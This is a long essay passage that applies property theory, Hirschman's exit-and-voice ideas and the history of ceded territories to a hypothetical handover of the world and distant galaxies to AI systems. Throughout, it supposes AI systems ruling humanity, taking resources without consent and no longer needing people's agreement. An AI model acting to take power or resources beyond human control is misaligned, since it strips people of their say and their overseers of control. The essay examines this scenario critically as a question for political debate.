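Cohen's main criticism of Nozick concerns the baseline. In Cohen's example (the numbers are invented), A and B live off the same open land, and each gets 10 units of food a year from it. A fences the land, organises the work and produces 40. A pays B 11 to work there and keeps 29. B has more than before, so A has met Nozick's condition.

Cohen points out that this comparison leaves out a lot. If B had fenced the land first, B might have organised the work just as well and now be keeping the 29. B may also dislike taking orders after years of deciding when to plant. Nozick asks only whether B is worse off than if the land had stayed open to all, and Cohen sees no reason to compare B's position with that possibility alone.

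The council's offer has the same weakness. A refuser with a comfortable enclave is no worse off than if nobody had ever built AI or left the Earth. But the refuser may have lost a great deal compared with a world where people built AI systems that stayed under human control and worked for everyone, or one where they took a few centuries to decide what to do with the stars. Nozick admitted that setting the baseline needed more investigation than he had given it.

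Cohen also questions the assumption that the world began by belonging to nobody. It might have belonged to everybody jointly, as a house can belong to a couple, so that no one could use any of it without the others' agreement. He imagines two people, Able and Infirm, of whom only Able can grow food. If the land has no owner, Able can take it and Infirm depends on his charity. If they own it jointly, Able needs Infirm's permission to plant anything, and Infirm can refuse until he is offered a decent share of the crop. On this view the schoolteacher could bargain over the galaxies even though she has no way of reaching one.

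Cohen saw that joint ownership would leave Able owning himself in name only, because Able couldn't even dig without permission. If eight billion people jointly owned the world, any one of them could stop everybody else from doing anything, which is the universal veto again. Joint ownership would therefore be a terrible rule for running the world, but it is still a useful reply to Nozick because it shows that he needs to defend his assumption that the world belongs to nobody.

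### Equal shares

Left-libertarians agree with Nozick that people own themselves but think that everyone has an equal claim to natural resources. In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), Hillel Steiner argues that each person is entitled to an equal share of the value of these resources, and that anyone who takes more owes the difference to a worldwide fund. Michael Otsuka, in *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003), would let people take unowned things only if they leave enough for everyone else to take an equally advantageous share. He compares shares by how advantageous they are because some people, such as those with disabilities, need more resources to live equally well.

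Without AI, refusers would get far less out of an acre or a star than accepters could, which raises the question of whether they should get more stars to make up for it. An accepter could fairly answer that refusers chose to do without AI and that other people needn't compensate them for that choice. An equal share measured in stars looks like a sensible compromise.

Nozick's Chamberlain example doesn't count against an equal division of this kind, because the fans must own their quarters before they can give them away, and the example doesn't cover how they should have got them. Mack (2022) reports in *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* that Steiner made the general point that Nozick's arguments have force only against rules that keep correcting what people hold, not against a single assignment of nature at the start. This applies unusually clearly to the galaxies, because nobody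 would have to give anything back. And once people had their shares, Nozick's own rules about gifts would let the accepters give theirs to the AI systems without wronging anyone.

Otsuka extends his rule to later generations. Each generation must give up resources at least as valuable as those it took by the time its members die, so that they are again available to everyone. AI systems that never died would not return anything at death, so a permanent transfer to them would break this rule unless they handed over some of the resources to every new generation.

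He also argues that living somewhere can count as agreeing to its government, even when leaving is hard, as long as people started with a fair share of the world's resources. If he is right, the council's 97% would mean considerably more had everyone first received a share they could take anywhere.

The number of claimants is not settled. Digital minds with interests of their own would presumably have claims too, and copying them would multiply those claims. A reader of *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, an online reply to a scenario in which people buy and sell galaxies, expects people to clone themselves to collect more. The essayist suggests counting a person and their clones as one claimant. That would work against crude cheating, but it seems harsh on a clone who has lived separately for two hundred years.

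### What the law says about owning space

Existing law would give the council no better title. Under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, is "not subject to national appropriation" by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. More than 110 countries have joined the treaty, including every major space power.

The Outer Space Treaty's ban on national appropriation plainly covers states. It probably also covers private ownership of a planet, because Article VI makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. Lawyers disagree more about extracted materials. Since 2015, American law has let US citizens own what they extract from an asteroid, while disclaiming any sovereignty over the asteroid itself. If extraction rights like these are valid, an AI-run company couldn't own a galaxy but could own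 whatever material it removed, which might be most of the galaxy after a few billion years.

The Outer Space Treaty also doesn't give anybody a share of space. Article I calls the use of space "the province of all mankind" but doesn't specify who gets what, and a state can withdraw on a year's notice. The treaty was drafted to stop the Cold War powers from claiming territory, not to deal with a change of ruler.

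*On owning galaxies* doubts that human property titles would mean anything to a superintelligence. The Aztecs owned a great deal of gold, and the Spanish took it anyway. This is a good reason not to rely on a certificate for two galaxies, but the council claims its offer is honest, so it has to work out what it owes even if no one could force it to deliver. The essay also observes that an AI with humanity's interests at heart would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took over. This fits equal shares much better than first come, first served.

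### What the shares come to

The amounts depend on how much of the universe anyone can reach. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a light signal sent today could never reach galaxies now more than about 16.5 billion light years away. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

If 10% of 8 billion people refuse the handover, there are 800 million refusers. The table compares an equal share with kh's minimum of a thousandth of an equal share per person, and with two smaller enclaves. The figures for stars per refuser are based on the low end of Ord's range, about 50 billion stars per galaxy.

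| Arrangement | All refusers together | Part of the reachable universe | Each refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2 billion galaxies | 10% | 2.5 galaxies |
| kh's minimum | 2 million galaxies | 0.01% | 1/400 of a galaxy |
| One galaxy for all refusers | 1 galaxy | 1 in 20 billion | About 60 stars |
| The Solar System, if only refusers lived there | 1 star | At most 1 in 10²¹ | 1/800 million of a star |

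If the refusers accepted one galaxy in full settlement, they would receive only one two-billionth of an equal share. The main proposal in *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* would fall short of kh's own minimum if more than about 400 people took it up and had no claim to anything else. kh partly anticipates this by suggesting that the refusers' resources should perhaps grow with their numbers.

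Estimates of the total vary. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* uses about 4 billion galaxies, which would make an equal share half a galaxy, while kh's rough guess of ten galaxies per person implies 80 billion. Ship speed matters even more. Ord explains that ships limited to a tenth of the speed of light would reach a thousandth as much matter, and an equal share would shrink to 1/400 of a galaxy. None of this changes the first two percentages in the table, and one galaxy is a tiny part of the whole on any of these estimates.

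Ord's figures also weaken any claim that there is no time to ask people. About three galaxies a year become permanently unreachable, so if humanity spent a thousand years arguing about how to divide the universe, it would lose some 3,000 galaxies out of 20 billion. People who died in the meantime of diseases that AI could cure would lose far more, but doctors could use AI to cure those diseases without anyone giving away the galaxies first.

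### Taking at a price

If the schoolteacher does have a claim to a share, we still need to ask what kind of protection it gives her. In a 1972 article, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished several ways the law can protect entitlements. Under a property rule, nobody may take a thing unless its holder agrees to the price. This is how the law protects a house against a neighbour who wants it. Under a liability rule, others may take or damage the thing if they pay what an outside body, usually a court, decides it is worth. This is how the law treats the same house when the state needs the land for a railway. The law also makes some entitlements, such as votes, inalienable, which means the holder can't sell them.

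The schoolteacher thinks nobody may take her share in the world unless she agrees, but under an opt-out the council may take it in return for an enclave.

Calabresi and Melamed give a good reason why the law sometimes allows this. They imagine a thousand people who each own a plot on land that a nearby town wants for a park. The townspeople value the park more than the owners value their plots, so a sale would benefit everyone. But the town needs every plot, so each owner can hold out for an enormous price, and the park never gets built. A world with eight billion owners would have the same problem on a much larger scale.

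This problem mostly disappears for galaxies. Holes spoil a park, but AI systems could settle the galaxies of people who agreed and leave the others alone. If 10% refused, the AI systems would still have 18 billion galaxies. The argument for overriding owners is much stronger for things that can't have holes in them, such as a country's courts, its air defences or the atmosphere.

Nozick has an argument that supports the council on those things. He thinks people may stop someone from doing something that merely risks harming them, but must then compensate her for the disadvantage. If we forbid an epileptic to drive, we owe him help getting around. Nozick uses this principle to explain how a minimal state could arise without everyone's consent. A protection agency that serves most people forbids the few who haven't joined to enforce their own rights against its clients, because they might punish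 the innocent. In return, it protects them. Likewise, AI systems could forbid refusers to keep nuclear weapons or build a rival AI, and compensate them by defending the enclave.

The principle justifies stopping people from doing risky things, but an AI system that takes a galaxy isn't stopping anyone from doing anything dangerous there. Someone who believes, like Bentham's Bulldog, that people would make terrible moral mistakes with those resources could say that human control of them is the danger. But that reasoning would let almost any powerful group take almost anything from people whose judgement it distrusted.

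Nozick also gives a reason not to let people take whatever they like as long as they pay. Suppose the schoolteacher would sell her share for as little as 10, and the AI systems would pay as much as 1,000. In a sale, she would get something in between. If the systems may take the share and pay her only the 10 that leaves her no worse off, they keep the whole gain of 990. Nozick thought it unfair for the taker to get all of the gain.

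### The shareholder who says no

Company law has dealt with a smaller version of the same problem, though company lawyers don't compare it to a handover. In nineteenth-century America, a company generally needed every shareholder's agreement before it could merge with another, so a single investor could block the deal or demand a large payment to let it through. States gradually replaced unanimity with a majority vote. In return, they gave dissenters a right of appraisal, which lets them have a court value their shares and make the company pay them in cash.

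Many of America's largest companies are incorporated in Delaware, where section 262 of the company code governs appraisal. The court must determine the fair value of the shares, excluding any value that comes from the merger or the expectation of it. Dissenters therefore get their share of the old company's value but none of the value the merger adds.

This can make refusing expensive. In 2015, Hewlett-Packard bought Aruba Networks for $24.67 a share, and some shareholders asked a court for an appraisal. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court decided that fair value was $19.10, roughly the deal price minus the gains the two companies expected from combining. Before interest, the shareholders who objected got over a fifth less than those who accepted the deal.

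The schoolteacher would do worse still if the council followed Delaware and ignored everything the handover made possible. Before AI, a distant galaxy was worth nothing to anyone on Earth because nobody could get there, so the council would value her 2.5 galaxies at zero. She might get a fair price for her flat and perhaps her share of the roads.

There is some case for giving refusers no share of the gains from AI rule. Accepters would be taking a risk, and if refusers got the same benefits without it, everyone would do better to refuse. People who build something also usually have a better claim to it than people who tried to stop them. If AI systems work out how to turn dust into cities, a refuser has no obvious claim to the cities.

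But she may have a claim to the dust. An American farmer who owns the oil under her field gets paid for it, even though it would be worthless if other people hadn't invented engines and drills. The company that extracts it keeps what its own skill adds. Steiner's view suggests a similar way to divide the gains from a handover. Suppose a finished galaxy would be worth 100 to AI systems, and building everything in it would cost them 60. They would bid up to 40 for the galaxy in its natural state, and the refusers would be entitled to their share of the 40, even though they did nothing to develop the technology that makes the galaxy valuable. They would have no claim to the other 60.

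The comparison with shareholders fails in several ways, mostly to the refuser's disadvantage. As with takeover bids, a shareholder chose to join. His certificate shows exactly what fraction of the company he owns, and the judge who values his shares doesn't work for the buyer. He can use the money to buy shares in another company, whereas the schoolteacher can't use her payment to buy into another universe. Appraisal also comes only after shareholders have voted for the merger. A council that offers payment without holding a vote leaves out the part of the arrangement that was supposed to make it acceptable to override the dissenter.

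### Does anybody want a galaxy?

The compromise that Bentham's Bulldog proposes assumes that people don't much want distant galaxies, which is plausible. A first house matters far more to someone than a thousand-and-first. Even one planet would be far more than the schoolteacher could use in an ordinary lifetime, let alone sixty stars. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* accepts that extra luxuries soon lose their value but denies that extra years of life do. A galaxy's energy can keep minds running, so a person with a thousand galaxies could live roughly a thousand times longer than a person with one. This is a serious point about accepters who want to live for trillions of years as digital minds, but it has less force for refusers, most of whom probably want something closer to an ordinary human life.

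The interests of the refusers' descendants are a strong reason to prefer a galaxy to the Solar System, but a much weaker reason to insist on two billion galaxies. If the 800 million refusers grew in number by 1% a year, and ten billion people could live around each star, they would fill the Solar System in about 250 years, one galaxy in about 2,700 and two billion galaxies in about 4,900. They couldn't travel fast enough to fill even one galaxy at that rate, but they would have to limit their numbers whatever they got, because steady growth quickly uses up any fixed share. They would gain more from a galaxy's longer-lived stars. The Sun will probably make the Earth too hot to live on in about a billion years, whereas the smallest stars burn for trillions.

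The descendants might also want the galaxies their ancestors gave up as useless. If they had spent a million years becoming vastly more intelligent, as kh hopes people eventually will, they might have excellent uses for those galaxies. The accepters' descendants might likewise want what their ancestors gave away.

If people care as little about distant galaxies as Bentham's Bulldog believes, the AI systems could buy the galaxies cheaply, but that doesn't entitle the systems to take them without consent. A man who never visits the field he inherited will probably sell it for a modest price, but a neighbour who wants it still has to ask him. The council can find out whether the schoolteacher would swap her 2.5 galaxies for a good hospital in the enclave by offering her the trade.

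People who sell their shares could get far too little for them. After the fall of the Soviet Union, Russia gave ordinary people vouchers for shares in state companies. As *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* recalls, most sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled the companies. Selling a galaxy to a buyer who knows far more about its value could go the same way. The essay would therefore forbid people to sell their shares or borrow against them, much as the law forbids them to sell an organ. Calabresi and Melamed would call the right to such a share inalienable. The ban would protect people from bad bargains but also prevent good ones, including the schoolteacher's hospital.

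The essay's other suggestion is to divide only the nearest regions now, perhaps everything within 1,000 light years, and leave each shell beyond that to a future civic process. This seems better for refusers, because people could correct a mistake before the next round and those not yet born would still have something to claim. But the AI systems would have to keep negotiating long after they had stopped needing anyone's agreement.

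Some people who want nothing for themselves from the distant universe still care what happens in it. Bentham's Bulldog allows that people would mind if somebody used it in ways that were "too ghastly", such as building giant torture chambers. For a refuser with that concern, more resources have no diminishing returns, because each extra galaxy she controls is one more where she knows nobody will build them. But with an equal share, the refusers could rule out torture in only a tenth of the reachable universe. They would do better to trade most of their 2 billion galaxies for an enforceable promise that nobody would be tortured in any of the other 18 billion. They could make that trade only if the council needed their agreement before it took their share. If it could take the share without their agreement and compensate them, they would have nothing to bargain with, and their views on torture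 would count only if the people or systems in charge chose to consider them.

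## Whether leaving can replace having a say

The schoolteacher could argue with the council for years without success, or she could tick a box and be living without AI by the summer. Some people think leaving is the better way to handle a disagreement. *Exit Voice and Empire* (srconstantin, 2014) describes leaving, or "exit", as fast, peaceful and clean, and having a say, or "voice", as slow, often coercive, and dependent on a lot of persuasion. Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor mentioned in the blog post, prefers exit outright. If he is right, the council's form gives the schoolteacher something better than the say she asked for.

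In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman agreed that leaving often works well, but he asked what happens to an organisation, and to the people still in it, when those who would have fought to improve it leave first.

### Trains, lorries and schools

Any firm, school or government can get worse through carelessness, and Hirschman wanted to know how the people running it find out. Some customers leave, sales fall, and the managers look for the cause. Others stay and complain, so the managers hear the cause directly. Leaving works best when some customers are alert and leave quickly, while others are sluggish and keep paying the firm while it fixes the problem. If they all left at the first lapse, the firm would go bankrupt before it could recover, and if none left, the managers might not notice.

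Hirschman thought competition from lorries had helped to keep Nigeria's railways bad, though economists would expect competition to improve them. The railways were losing traffic even on the 800-mile haul of groundnuts from the north to the ports, where trains should have had the advantage. The shippers who suffered most from poor service switched to lorries, and they were also the ones who would have complained the most. Losing their business didn't worry the managers much, because they could count on public money.

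Hirschman also explained why the people who care most about quality tend to leave first when it falls. Imagine a school that charges 5 and two mothers, one willing to pay up to 6 for it and the other up to 10. (The numbers are invented.) Another school, just as good, charges 8. If the first school raises its fee to 7, the first mother leaves and the second stays. If the fee stays at 5 but the teaching gets worse, the first mother minds about as much as she would a fee increase of 0.5, so she stays. The second minds as much as she would an increase of 4, so she moves her child to the school that charges 8. Hirschman thought state schools lost their most demanding parents to private schools in much this way.

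Many of the refusers who moved to an enclave would otherwise have read the AI courts' judgments closely or organised a march when something went wrong. Accepters with milder doubts would have to manage without them.

### A monopoly that likes to see people go

Hirschman worried about the "lazy monopoly", which is content to do its job badly, as much as about the monopoly that charges as much as it can. A little competition helps a lazy monopoly, because the customers who would have caused trouble go elsewhere. He saw the same thing in politics. Rulers in Latin America were often happy for their critics to go into exile. A Colombian law of the 1960s offered former presidents as many US dollars for living abroad as they would have received in pesos at home, when a dollar was worth at least five pesos.

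Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978) adds evidence from the mass emigration to America before the First World War. Many of the emigrants were actual or potential socialists, anarchists and reformers, and a study of Italy found that more emigration went with a smaller socialist vote. Similarly, even if the council built the enclave out of real respect for the refusers, AI rule could meet much less opposition afterwards.

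Departures can also help the people who stay. Several European countries gave more people the vote while emigration was high, and Hirschman suggests that governments may have felt safe doing so because many of the discontented had left. Similarly, AI systems might give more freedom to the people who accepted their rule once determined opponents had left. That freedom would be worth having, but people would get it because they posed no threat.

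### Staying to fight

Loyalty, as Hirschman used the word, often keeps an unhappy member from leaving. A loyal member stays longer than she otherwise would and uses the time to press for changes rather than simply obeying. If she threatens to leave, people take the threat seriously because they know how hard leaving would be for her. She might also join a boycott, which Hirschman placed between exit and voice because boycotters promise to return if things improve. He thought loyalty was most useful where leaving was easiest, because without it everyone who cared would leave before anyone had tried to fix things.

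If the schoolteacher stays to oppose AI rule from inside, she still counts as having accepted it under the argument for the opt-out, because she knew about the enclave and could have gone there. Her staying would raise the figure that the council quotes against her. But the Laws in Plato's Crito let Socrates try to persuade Athens as well as leave it, and someone who is still trying to persuade a government hasn't obviously agreed to whatever it does.

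The council could add a box to the form for people who stay but object. If 30% of adults ticked it, the council could no longer claim that AI ruled only people who had agreed to it, and that claim was the reason for offering the opt-out.

### Leaving only part of the way

Some things are impossible to leave completely. A father can take his son out of a bad state school, but the boy will grow up among doctors, jurors and voters who went to one. Hirschman concluded that people can stop contributing to such things but still have to live with the results. Likewise, an American official who resigned over the Vietnam War still belonged to the country that was fighting it. Hirschman thought the main reason to leave in these cases is to fight from outside.

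Montanaro's *Discursive Exit* is about people who leave and publicly explain why. For example, some women refused to take part in the Women's March, a large American protest movement that began in 2017, because they rejected its claims of unity and solidarity. Their absence put pressure on the organisers only because people knew why they stayed away.

A woman who opted out and lived in a zone on Earth would be in the same position as the father. AI systems outside the border would affect the climate, the spread of diseases and perhaps how much sunlight reached the ground. They would also shape what her sister thought and what her former pupils learned at school. She would have given up her say in those decisions but would still live with their results. At least she could write to people outside and campaign for changes, if the AI systems let her letters through.

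The sealed galaxy in *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* is different, because nothing that AI did elsewhere could reach the schoolteacher, so she really would have left. She might still care what became of everyone else, but caring about a place doesn't usually give a person a say in it. A Norwegian who is upset about how New Zealand treats its prisoners has no vote there. The comparison isn't quite fair to the schoolteacher, though, because the Norwegian never had a vote in New Zealand, while she had one in the world she left. To get away from AI, she had to give up that vote and any chance to argue with the people there again.

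### Eight missing votes

The timing of an offer to leave can decide whether the handover happens. Suppose a hundred people will vote on it, 52 against and 48 in favour, and nobody changes their mind, but anyone who moves to the enclave loses their vote. If the offer comes before the vote and five opponents accept it, the handover passes 48 to 47, whereas it would have failed had the offer come afterwards.

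| | Against | In favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vote comes first | 52 | 48 | The handover fails |
| 4 opponents leave first | 48 | 48 | Tie |
| 5 opponents leave first | 47 | 48 | The handover passes |
| 8 opponents leave first | 44 | 48 | The handover passes |

If eight opponents leave for the enclave before the vote, they get what they wanted for themselves. But the other 44 opponents lose their majority and must live under AI rule or leave too. The eight may not have intended this. Each could have reasoned, like people who accept a handover they don't want, that one vote would almost certainly make no difference.

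So the vote should come before the offer, or at least before anyone has to act on it. Even that may not be enough, because a council that loses can open the enclave anyway and hold another vote the next year, after some of the winning side have left. It would be safer to let people who leave keep their vote on the handover as long as the question might come back. Many countries let emigrants vote, and French citizens living abroad elect eleven members of the National Assembly.

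The same problem would arise after a handover. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a legal process for humans to take back control if the handover comes early. Suppose that ten years later, 45 of the 92 people who stayed want to use it. They lose 45 to 47. If the eight refusers had voted with them, they would have won 53 to 47. Accepters might say that people who have left shouldn't decide how others live. That seems right if the refusers live in a sealed galaxy, but it is much less convincing if they live across a border from the AI systems and could lose their enclave if those systems stopped allowing it.

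The result also depends on who moves. If eight supporters of AI rule set up an AI-run town elsewhere before the vote, the handover fails 52 to 40.

### Leipzig, 1989

Hirschman's book mostly treats exit and voice as rivals, and East Germany fitted this well for most of its forty years. Millions left for West Germany before the East German government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, including many who might have opposed the government at home. Afterwards the government used exit against its critics. It let West Germany buy the freedom of political prisoners, and in 1976 it revoked the singer Wolf Biermann's citizenship while he was on tour in the West.

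In East Germany in 1989, leaving and protesting worked together. Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans that September, and tens of thousands crossed. Others crowded into the West German embassy in Prague until the authorities let them go west by train. At Monday evening demonstrations in Leipzig, some people chanted that they wanted to get out, and others answered that they were staying. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched there, and the police didn't stop them. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

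In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) explains why people leaving East Germany led others to protest in the streets. One reason he gives is that the departures made the state look weak, since it could no longer keep people in, as it had built the Wall to do. They also shocked loyal citizens who had not planned to leave, and some of them finally spoke out. And people who had decided in private to leave met crowds at stations and embassies who had decided the same, which turned their leaving into something like a protest.

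Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, develops a theory of how departures affect collective action. In an earlier article, Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim compared East German districts and found that those with more departures had more protest, but only up to a point. Beyond it, districts with more departures had less protest, presumably because too many of the people who would have marched together had left.

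An orderly opt-out would remove most of what made the departures of 1989 powerful. East Germans left in defiance of their government, so every departure was a small defeat for it. The council would provide the transport, so each departure would show its scheme working as intended. East Germans could also follow events on West German television, and they knew which of their colleagues and neighbours had disappeared. A council that wanted departures to give people more of a say could publish the number of refusers each month, along with their reasons, and let them write home, which would be easy if they were still on Earth but impossible if they were in a galaxy beyond anyone's reach.

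### Voting with one's feet

Other writers think Hirschman's readers have been too suspicious of exit. Warren (2011), in *Voting with Your Feet*, starts from the all-affected principle, which political theorists usually take to mean giving people a voice. Warren argues that the right and the means to leave can also give people power with little effort, especially those who are otherwise ignored. A poor family may never get a hearing from the school board, but a voucher that pays for a place elsewhere gives the school a reason to listen.

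In The Volokh Conspiracy's *My New "The Week" Article on "The Case for Empowering Americans"*, the law professor Ilya Somin calls the near-powerlessness of the individual voter one of the worst flaws in American democracy. Voters also have little reason to study the issues, because one ballot almost never decides anything, whereas a person choosing where to live gets what she chooses and so has good reason to research the choice. On this view, the schoolteacher has been asking for the wrong thing. Her vote in a worldwide ballot would be one in six billion, while the form lets her decide for certain whether AI runs her own life.

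Leaving can replace having a say over the parts of life that differ from place to place. If the schoolteacher wants a school where a human teaches thirty children, moving to one will do more for her than any vote. But leaving gives her no influence over what happens to everyone else, while a vote gives her a little, which she could increase by persuading other people.

Some societies have kept their leaders in check almost entirely through people's freedom to leave. Hirschman describes the Nambikuara of central Brazil, drawing on the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's reports from the 1940s. When a chief was too demanding or couldn't find enough food, families left and joined a band with a better chief. They had many bands to choose from, a chief lost his position if everyone left, and a family that had made a mistake could move again. If people who refused AI rule had all three of these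 advantages, they might need much less of a say.

Most versions of the opt-out offer two destinations, the enclave and everywhere else. Rival AI systems could run thousands of different cities, which would let people who accept AI rule move between them, much as in Nozick's framework. But someone who objected to AI rule itself would still have only one place to go. Having several providers also doesn't guarantee that any of them improves. Hirschman pointed out that if several equally poor firms each lose a hundred customers a month and gain a hundred from one another, sales never fall and no firm has a reason to improve. People unhappy with one AI-run city might move from city to city like this for years, even though the fault lay in something all the cities shared.

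People who opt out could have a way back if they live in a zone on Earth or elsewhere in the Solar System. A way back would let them correct mistakes, and it would also help them put pressure on the AI-run world. A boycott puts pressure on an organisation because the boycotters may return, and the AI-run world would gain nothing by making concessions to people who couldn't come back.

The Nambikuara also show the limits of a politics based on leaving. Hirschman notes that societies like theirs were no match for the centralised ones that grew up elsewhere. People who opted out of AI rule and learned to settle every quarrel by splitting up would live beside an AI-run society more powerful and better organised than any before it.

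### Whether anyone would miss them

People have long hoped that rulers would behave better for fear of losing people. Montesquieu thought the bill of exchange, which let merchants move their wealth abroad without a trace, had forced princes to govern more wisely. In 1778 the French statesman Turgot wrote that the ease of escaping to America would force European governments to become just and enlightened. Both assumed that rulers needed the money and the people that might leave.

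Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, show how much depends on that need. In their model a government takes something worth 1 from a citizen, perhaps through a new tax. She can put up with it, leave, or complain, which costs her some effort. If she complains, the government either gives it back or ignores her, and if it ignores her she can still leave. Having her stay is worth L to the government, because of the work, taxes or support she provides. Once she has complained, the government gets the following:

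| | She would stay anyway | She would leave |
|---|---|---|
| The government gives way | L | L |
| The government ignores her | 1 + L | 1 |

If she would stay anyway, the government does better to ignore her. If she would leave, it gives way only when L is greater than 1, meaning it would rather keep her than what it took. Complaining therefore works only for people who can credibly leave and whom the government needs. Clark and colleagues' example is the Wallenberg family, which controlled about 40% of the Swedish stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low, with little need for the family to complain.

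Their model is about human governments, and this report applies it to AI. AI systems that did all the work themselves would need nothing from the schoolteacher, so L would be close to zero. A better enclave would make leaving more attractive to her, but it wouldn't make anyone in the AI-run world more eager to keep her. A very good one would make her less likely to complain, since she could leave instead of making the effort. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats voice as a way for members to get a share of what an organisation gains by keeping them, so if it gains nothing, they have nothing to share.

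American history has a smaller version of this change. Somin has used the example of Black Southerners under segregation, most of whom couldn't vote. After about 1910, large numbers moved north, and some of the white employers who depended on their labour raised wages or supported better schools in response. Others tried to keep people from leaving, and the city of Macon, Georgia, demanded $25,000 for a licence to recruit workers for jobs elsewhere. After the Second World War, machines took over the cotton harvest, picking nearly all of it by the late 1960s. In 1962, segregationist groups called Citizens' Councils bought Black families one-way bus tickets to northern cities to embarrass northern liberals. By then, it also no longer mattered much to cotton growers whether those families stayed.

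Needing people can also make a government treat them worse. Hirschman compares Ireland and East Germany, which were both losing people fast in the 1950s. About 15 in every 1,000 Irish people were leaving each year towards the end of the decade, and in 1958 Ireland adopted an economic plan meant to give them reasons to stay. East Germany built a wall to keep people in. AI systems that had no use for the schoolteacher's labour would at least have no reason to stop her leaving, so she would lose her bargaining power but could leave more safely.

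Models like these leave out part of what voice does. A government often doesn't know how a policy is working until people complain, and it may want the policy to work as much as they do. People who can't leave are also sometimes the quickest to organise, as has happened when rulers raised the price of water or fuel. An AI that cared about people would presumably want to hear from them, and might do what they asked without any threat. That would be a real form of voice, but people would have it because of the AI's character. The council could offer it just as easily without an enclave, so it wouldn't come from the right to leave.

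Hirschman came to think he had undervalued voice in another way. He had listed the time and effort of taking part as drawbacks, but later argued that many people value taking part for its own sake. The schoolteacher may enjoy her town meetings even when she loses. A human-run enclave could give her plenty of them, and in this respect she might have more voice than the people who accept AI rule, whose votes would decide less and less.

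Human work won't lose its value all at once. Early in a handover, power stations would still need engineers and data centres would still need electricians, so people could threaten to stop work or leave and expect a response. Someone like the schoolteacher, whose absence would worry nobody, would need those engineers' support. The time to demand a vote for the enclave's residents on whatever still affects them would be while the AI-run world depended on people who might refuse to work for it.

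## When territory changed hands and residents could leave

Governments have often handed whole populations to a new ruler, and for at least two centuries many of their treaties have offered residents who objected a chance to leave. These cases provide some evidence about what happens when the people making a transfer also run the opt-out.

The comparison with AI is this report's own, and the cases differ in three ways. The new rulers were human, so their subjects could shame, bribe or outlive them. People who refused could move to other countries that already had working schools and courts. Later events could also undo the transfers, as when Alsace returned to France after 47 years. All three differences made refusing easier than it would be under the council's scheme, so if the option to leave did little to justify these transfers, the council's opt-out would probably do less.

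### The right of option

When one state cedes territory to another, its inhabitants normally take the new state's nationality. A right of option lets them keep their old one. EHNE, an online encyclopaedia of European history, traces this right to an older right to emigrate. For example, the Treaty of Ryswick (1697) allowed Alsatians who had become subjects of the French king to leave with their property.

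Austria and Russia set the modern pattern in May 1815. A Russian subject in territory ceded to Austria could keep that status by making a declaration and emigrating before a deadline. Anyone who missed either step became an Austrian subject and could never change back. Most later options to keep one's nationality worked similarly, but the time allowed ranged from one year in Savoy and Nice, which France gained in 1860, to six years in Schleswig, which Denmark lost in 1864.

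The council's form follows the same pattern, since silence means acceptance and refusal means moving. Neither rule is necessary. When Monaco's former towns of Menton and Roquebrune joined France in 1861, the inhabitants voted on the change, and those who disliked the result could keep Monegasque nationality without leaving home. They still had to obey French law, so this option would satisfy only refusers who cared more about which community they belonged to than about who governed them. Keeping that nationality also depended on Monaco still existing. After a handover of the whole world, refusers who stayed at home could have a human nationality only if some human state survived to grant it.

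States had their own reasons to offer the option. EHNE describes it as a way to get rid of the residents most hostile to the new sovereign, which matches Hirschman's account of rulers who were glad to see their critics leave.

### Alsace-Lorraine, 1871

Germany took Alsace and part of Lorraine from France after the war of 1870–71. According to Econlib's *Alsace-Lorraine*, an old encyclopaedia entry, the stated reason was defence against a French war of revenge. Article 2 of the Treaty of Frankfurt let French subjects born and living there stay French if they made a declaration and moved to France by 1 October 1872.

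The hard part of opting for France was moving. The Spectator's *The Last Days of "Option" in Alsace-Lorraine*, published three weeks before the deadline, complained that a declaration for France didn't count unless the person also completed the move, at whatever cost "in sentiment or property". People who left could keep their property in the region, which lowered the financial cost. Hartmann, in *L'option*, reports that few country people opted. Most optants came from towns of more than 4,000 people and were workers, craftsmen or middle class. Leaving was harder for farmers, who could keep their fields in Alsace but couldn't work them from France, than for clerks, who could find office work in Paris.

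Nearly 508,000 people declared for France, according to EHNE, compared with 1.6 million French nationals in the annexed territory. Most of the declarations came from people who already lived elsewhere and only had to visit a town hall or a consulate. Archives d'Alsace's *Les optants pour la nationalité française (1872-1873)* (2013) gives about 160,000 declarations made inside the annexed territory and about 388,000 on the French lists. These figures add up to more than EHNE's total, partly because some people declared twice.

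According to EHNE, only about 130,000 people left, so at least 30,000 must have declared for France and then stayed. The real number was probably much higher, because some of those who left declared only after reaching France. The German authorities annulled the declarations of people who hadn't emigrated, and the archives still hold lists of their names from 1874.

Those 30,000 or more people are evidence against treating staying as consent. If the Germans had reasoned like the council, they could have announced that 92% of the inhabitants accepted German rule. But that 92% included tens of thousands of people who had formally told a German official that they wanted to remain French. They stayed for a farm, a job or a sick parent, and the treaty made them German anyway.

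Leaving is also an unreliable measure of refusal. Nearly a third of the emigrants were between 17 and 21, and avoiding German military service was a major motive. Conversely, nearly 3,000 people from the region who were living elsewhere opted for Germany, and most were prisoners and soldiers whom this choice released from military service. Many people would also answer a form about a handover to AI with something else in mind, such as a debt or a divorce.

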